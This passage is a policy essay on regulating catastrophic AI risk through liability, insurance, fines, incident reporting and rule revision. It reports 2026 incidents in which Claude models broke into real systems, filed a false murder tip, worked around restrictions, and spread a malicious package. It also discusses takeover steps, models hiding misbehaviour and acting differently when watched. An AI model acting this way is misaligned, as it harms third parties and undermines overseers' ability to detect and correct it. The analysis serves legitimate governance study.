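| 0.1% | $2 trillion |

A company with $100 billion could not pay the last two awards, so the problem that punitive damages were meant to solve comes back once w falls below 2 percent.

N can also be too large. Suppose a court valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would then cost $80 billion, which a large company might be able to pay. A chance of one in 10,000 would cost $8 trillion. Many of the researchers who worry about extinction think the chance is far higher than that, and paying for a risk that large would bankrupt any developer.

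Weil concedes that liability works badly if smaller harms are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are. He is probably right about many kinds of failure. The clinical-trial system exposed itself because its goal was narrow and it did not wait. But the failure people most need a rule to prevent is a system that behaves well until it can overcome human control, and such a system would give no one a reason to sue before then.

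Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms without reducing the large risk. When a reader raised this, Weil agreed this was a danger and said the formula should give heavy weight to how closely an injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. But the formula divides each victim's EP by the average, so it only moves money between victims. The total would stay the same even if every injury were only loosely tied to the catastrophe. And a company that prevented every small harm would pay nothing, however dangerous its system was.

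### Insurers as regulators

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous abilities. A company could deploy its system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself, and he suggests a similar requirement for training. The insurer would in effect issue the licence, and it would be more cautious than an eager founder. But it would have no better evidence about alignment than a licensing authority, and if it also expected no lawsuits before a catastrophe, it would have little reason to charge much.

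Insurers have sometimes made dangerous activities safer. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout describes how American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. But insured people may also take less care, because someone else will pay. Trout finds that insurers reduce harm overall only where companies were already taking too little care. Studies of pollution fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced rare disasters such as leaks from storage tanks, but it had little effect on frequent small spills or even made them worse.

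He thinks frontier AI is promising for the same reason. Developers are racing for market share, and each would rather let a competitor pay for safety research that helps them all. An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain from that research whichever company used it.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more pessimistic because of what happened with cyber insurance. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. They assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details, and mostly set premiums by revenue and industry, which gave customers little reason to improve their security. Attackers also kept changing their methods. After an unexpected surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. The lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigators'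 findings off the record so that nobody could use them in court.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain protections, such as a second login step. Even a crude premium based on a company's size, he argues, makes it expensive to deploy AI widely, which would slow the race a little. He also argues that insurers can price rare disasters well once they pay attention. In the 1970s, he writes, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which he considers much more accurate than the government's one in 20,000. The comparison is doubtful. The government's figure was Rasmussen's estimate for core melts, and at one in 400 the world's reactors would have had about 50 core melts by now, but they have had five. The insurers may also have counted less severe incidents, but then the two figures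 measure different things.

Both sides agree that the market will not do this on its own. By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy as much cover as they wanted, even against lawsuits over much smaller harms. Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover each, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and mostly wait to see what claims came in. He would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry cover, at least $2 billion each, against named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude those catastrophes, and developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary, as the largest companies often do now. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse such large policies, so he wants the developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. If they did not, the government could force insurance companies to offer cover jointly.

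This would give insurers a financial reason to think about AI catastrophes every day. But the policy limit would cap an insurer's losses just as a company's assets cap its own. If a system has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, but an insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to lose only $4 million. Trout accepts that nobody can commercially insure against extinction. He hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes will also make extinction less likely, and Weil assumes something similar about lawsuits.

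### Fines for dangerous conduct

The police fine drivers for speeding even if they have not hit anyone. A government could likewise fine an AI developer for breaking a safety duty, long before any catastrophe. If officials catch a breach with probability d and impose a fine F, breaking the rule does not pay when

d × F > the money saved by breaking it

Suppose a company saves $1 billion by skipping a precaution and has a 20 percent chance of being caught. A fine must exceed $5 billion to deter it. A company with $100 billion could pay that, and a court would still exist to collect it. In the earlier example, liability for a trillion-dollar accident gave the same company only a $500 million incentive to take the precaution. Current fines are much too low. California's $1 million maximum could not deter a company from skipping a precaution to save $1 billion, even if officials caught every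 breach.

Fines avoid the two weaknesses of liability but lose its main advantage, because lawmakers must again specify the right conduct. Lawmakers can set fines for training runs above an approved size, tests on internet-connected computers, or false reports to inspectors, but they cannot usefully fine a company for building a misaligned system if nobody can tell that it is misaligned.

Shavell concludes that governments should usually combine regulation with liability. Regulation sets a minimum, and companies with unusually risky projects do more than the minimum because they fear having to pay damages. This combination suits AI accidents that a company can pay for, such as a faulty medical chatbot or an agent that crashes a customer's network. For an untestable failure, nearly all the deterrence would have to come from penalties on conduct that officials can observe beforehand.

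A company that faces $2 billion in punitive damages for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it. Lawmakers who adopt Weil's proposal would therefore need to penalize concealment even more heavily, and could reduce the damages for a company that reports promptly.

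## Revising rules from small failures before a large one

Airline pilots once had the same reason to keep quiet about near misses. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early over the hills west of Washington's Dulles airport and barely cleared a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same descent and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting confidential reports of such mistakes. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

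Lawmakers could try to regulate AI the same way, correcting the rules after small failures until the rules can prevent a failure that nobody would survive. For this to work, somebody has to notice each small failure, report it to people who can act on it, and find out why it happened. Lawmakers then have to change the rules, and developers have to apply the changes before building the next model.

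### What developers must report

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The European code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These periods start when the company learns of the incident, so a company can avoid the deadlines by not looking for incidents.

California's definition covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm: a theft of model weights that hurts someone, a loss of control that hurts someone, and harm from one of the law's catastrophic risks. A theft or loss of control that hurts no one doesn't qualify under these three, even though it could warn of a worse incident. The fourth kind covers near misses. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed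 to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

From 2027 the emergency office will publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes identifying details. This protects trade secrets, but another developer could hardly use the summary to find the same fault in its own systems. TWA's pilots needed United to share enough detail for them to recognize the same problem.

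Employees can fill some of the gaps, but Winter and Bullock point out that California's new whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer who happens to see something alarming has to rely on older laws, which mainly protect people who report rule violations.

Public databases depend on what companies disclose. On 1 September 2026 the incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). It listed three organisations whose systems Claude models had entered without permission between April and July. Eight days later Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert interviewed by Reuters suspects the leading companies have had other incidents that they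 missed or kept to themselves.

### A false tip about a murder

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. The tip went to spam, and no investigator received it.

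On 28 September, Anthropic discovered that its model had made a false tip about an unsolved murder, and it told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to call the police, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the 81-day delay by only about eight days. No such deadline seems to have applied. Nobody was hurt, and if the model deceived anyone, it did not deceive Anthropic.

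One of the more serious incidents took even longer to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins and published them within a week. But the search had missed a batch of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found the fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases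 as serious.

That is a thorough search, and few companies in any industry would publish the embarrassing parts. It also shows how much detection depends on someone keeping records and thinking to check them. A 737 could not hide its cracks from inspectors, but METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. It wants developers to protect monitoring tools as carefully as security systems.

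The next step is to explain the failure. In the case of the tip, Anthropic's instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The company thinks the model was producing example text and not trying to deceive anyone. This account explains why the instructions did not stop the model, but only partly explains why the model did not treat sending invented evidence to the police as wrong.

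Which rule a regulator should change depends on what caused the break-ins. If the cause was a misconfigured network connection, the regulator should require better checks on test environments. That rule would not fix the main problem if the models were too willing to attack real systems. According to a list of criticisms in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from the letter. The most worrying case supports the explanation that the models were too willing to attack. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Mythos 5 went to considerable lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside parties installed it, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems.

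Air accident investigators have powers that AI investigators lack. The NTSB can publish its findings without the airline's approval. METR is investigating the break-ins because Anthropic invited it to, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

Anthropic was much quicker to change its practices than to notice the false tip. It ended the test process and added a validation step, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. By 9 October, when it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it had found a wider pattern. Claude had also run commands on a university server through a software flaw, submitted a real government form when the practice copy would not open, and accessed data available only for a fee. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude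 works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

It then cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and began to fix or remove training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tools will stop cases nobody has seen yet, which is harder than catching cases the engineers already know.

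All these changes were to one company's practices. No law changed, and no other developer had to do anything. Anthropic also didn't learn the lesson before the next model. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic also finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate of about one model every six weeks, Anthropic would finish training roughly eight more models in the time it took to write a rule, if writing it took a year.

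### How far a rule falls behind

Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that L months pass between a failure and the moment when a corrected rule applies. Capability will meanwhile have grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

METR measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. It used to estimate that this task length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table applies both doubling times to four real delays.

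| Delay | Months | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the false tip to the call to the police | 2.7 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| From the January break-in to its discovery | About 7 | 2 times | 3.8 times |
| From the 2022 rule on chip exports to its correction | About 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| From the Asilomar conference to the first US rules on recombinant DNA | 16 | 4.9 times | 22 times |

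If a company takes seven months to find a failure and the government then takes twelve to change a rule, the new rule applies to models that can handle tasks 38 times as long as at the start, because the growth over the two delays multiplies (3.8 × 10). The chip rule was also unusually fast.

A model that can do tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, and some rules stay useful as models improve. Keeping security tests off the open internet, for example, is good advice for almost any model. A lag in revising rules matters most for rules that depend on how capable a model is, such as those that set which test it must pass or how securely it must be contained.

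### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

A regulator who wants to use the formula needs to know d, and the best evidence about it is inside the companies. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup, and guess that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 percent of it.

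The main evidence is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR put little weight on informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Employees answered the polls quickly, and a faster programmer does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

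This uncertainty has a large effect on the lag, because doubling the pace of progress squares the factor by which a rule falls behind. If capability used to double every seven months, a rule that took a year fell behind by a factor of 3.3. If progress is now k times as fast, that factor becomes 3.3^k, which is about 5 for METR's low estimate of 1.3, 11 for its central estimate and 35 for its high estimate of 3.

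Outsiders cannot narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of what might slow progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could say that it saw no major obstacle in the next twelve months and had little confidence in this conclusion, but it could not show why. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

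His second reason is a good one for keeping the evidence from competitors, but it hardly applies to a government agency that can keep a secret. The public version can also mislead. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described a true figure above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was compatible with both 1.97 and 1.2. A regulator who assumed 1.2 would expect to lose a factor of about 4 from a year's delay, whereas the private indicator implied about 10.

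### Strict rules first, then evidence

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 faced the same delays but made them much less dangerous by starting with strict rules. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The guidelines banned a few experiments, such as inserting the gene for botulinum toxin, and assigned every other kind to one of four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to sealed cabinets in an isolated building. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss spent more than a year breeding a strain that needed chemicals absent from the human gut.

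Researchers then tested the steps to the feared catastrophe one at a time. A laboratory bacterium could start an epidemic only if it survived outside the laboratory, spread between people and carried a gene that made them ill. Volunteers swallowed the usual laboratory strain, and it failed to settle in their guts. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that nobody was likely to turn this strain into an epidemic germ by accident. The experiment with mouse virus DNA followed. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special permission.

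The NIH guidelines were easier to revise because they were conditions on research grants rather than a statute. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none, so the NIH could change the guidelines without waiting for a vote.

Whether rules start out strict or lax matters more than how quickly officials revise them. Scientists lose time when officials are slow to relax strict rules, but the public stays exposed for all L months when officials are slow to tighten lax ones. AI policy began lax, with companies selling powerful models before any law covered them, so almost every revision now has to tighten the rules.

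Regulators could partly copy the experiments. An AI takeover would also need several steps, such as escaping from a company's computers, acquiring money or hardware, and avoiding detection. Testers can test each step on its own and show that a weak model fails at it, which would justify relaxing the rules for that model. Unlike a bacterium, however, a capable model might behave differently when it is being watched, or combine skills it has shown separately into a plan.

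James Watson signed the original appeal for a pause but soon regretted it and thought the guidelines wasted money on an imaginary danger. He was largely right about the danger, but nobody knew this in 1974, and scientists learned it from experiments that the guidelines allowed. Like NASA's quarantine, the episode can't show whether the containment would have held against a dangerous germ.

### Building capacity before writing rules

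Winter and Bullock instead propose radical optionality, a strategy in which governments hold off on heavy regulation but prepare to regulate well, and spend almost any amount of money on that preparation. They argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a programme with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would still be worth its cost.

Much of their programme would help rule-makers learn from small failures. They want developers to give sensitive information to an agency that can protect it, and to publish the rest. The agency could then see evidence like the material Anthropic removed from METR's report. An abandoned federal proposal would have done some of this with very little effort. They estimate that about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department one email every few months. They also want independent auditors, better protection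 for whistleblowers and definitions that an agency can update. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) adds that governments must be able to hire experts, and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

They oppose writing strict rules now because governments have usually predicted technology badly, and a bad rule is hard to remove. The $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed bill SB 1047 seemed sensible in the summer of 2024. But in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

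This reflects a dispute about how much evidence should come before regulation. Supporters of precaution argue that even a small chance of extinction outweighs a large but limited benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies stopped. Since nobody can settle the question by calculation, they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

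The rule of thumb is weaker for this purpose than it looks. People have survived every technology in the historical record, because otherwise nobody would be left to keep it. The record is therefore good evidence about technologies whose failures people can correct, but it provides very little evidence about others. Winter and Bullock partly concede this when they write that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons and wait to see what happened.

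Critics can also object that a government with excellent capacity and no rule may act too late. Suppose that an unprepared government needs three years to respond to a clear warning and a prepared one needs six months. If the warning comes four years before the disaster, both respond in time. If it comes a year before, only the prepared government does. If it comes a month before, or never, both fail. A strict rule already in force works without a warning, provided that it is the right rule.

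Winter and Bullock reply that informed officials and clear legal powers will help a government carry out any policy, including a ban, so people who want a ban should support the preparations too. They accept that a substantive response may become necessary if dangerous systems are close. They add that an optional power can be used very quickly, as the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic showed in June.

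The June order also shows a weakness, because officials acted quickly without a published standard for when they should act, and another president might have done nothing. One reader of Bullock's article said that deciding to use the option was the harder problem. Another doubted that expert regulators could flourish in the United States, where the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

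Lawmakers can decide beforehand by passing a rule that takes effect automatically when a model reaches a trigger. Winter and Bullock list if-then commitments among the flexible tools they favour, so the two sides agree more than they seem to. They still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody can tell whether a model has reached the trigger.

### Rehearsing the response

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies and governments have planned much more for preventing failures than for responding to them. Nuclear regulators and health officials developed their emergency procedures over decades, largely by handling emergencies. Mengesha thinks AI leaves too little time for this, and that the emergencies could be too severe to learn from.

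The proposed substitute is a public registry of scenarios. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself, and nobody is sure how dangerous it is. AI developers, cloud providers, power companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials would compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills. A company could post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

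Filing plans would help with a problem seen in experiments on climate cooperation. Groups often contribute enough to avoid a disaster when players know exactly how much is needed, but contributions collapse when the threshold is uncertain, partly because each player doubts that the others will contribute. AI companies don't know where the dangerous threshold is either, and each has reason to doubt that its rivals would stop. A published plan backed by money would give them some reason to trust each other.

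Drills can be surprisingly informative, as NASA's quarantine rehearsal was. A drill could show that a cloud provider needs nine hours, rather than the planned one, to find and shut down every copy of a model, or that nobody at an agency answers the phone on a Sunday. Such a drill tests the people and machines that would have to respond to the real event, but an actor has to play the hostile AI and can try only what people have thought of.

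Mengesha's plans are meant for failures after which people can still respond. The registry might stop a partial escape from becoming a complete one, which would be very valuable, but it would not help once a system can defeat the responders.

### Which small failures are worth learning from

Some of the 2026 incidents resemble a loss of control more than others. The false tip mostly exposed a gap in a list of instructions, and a better list would have prevented it. Claude's habit of working around restrictions is more relevant, because a system that took control from people would have to do the same on a larger scale. But Claude did it to finish tasks people had set, and it left a record. In one of the security tests, an unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Anthropic reasonably found this encouraging, but it is good news only if the model would also stop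 when stopping conflicted with its goals.

A regulator should therefore give most attention to failures in which a model evades oversight, even if they do no damage, and less to those that only embarrass a company. California's fourth kind of incident is a start, and an agency could extend it to evasion during tests. The agency could also require developers to share the transcripts with one another within days, as United could have done with TWA.

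Small failures will probably become less useful as evidence as models improve. Careless systems cause most of the incidents that people notice, because careful ones leave less to find. If developers train away clumsy misbehaviour and some of what remains is well hidden, reports will fall, and officials might conclude that their rules are working. Revising the rules after small failures can make AI safer only as long as people survive the failures, can see them, and have reason to think that a large one would happen in a similar way.
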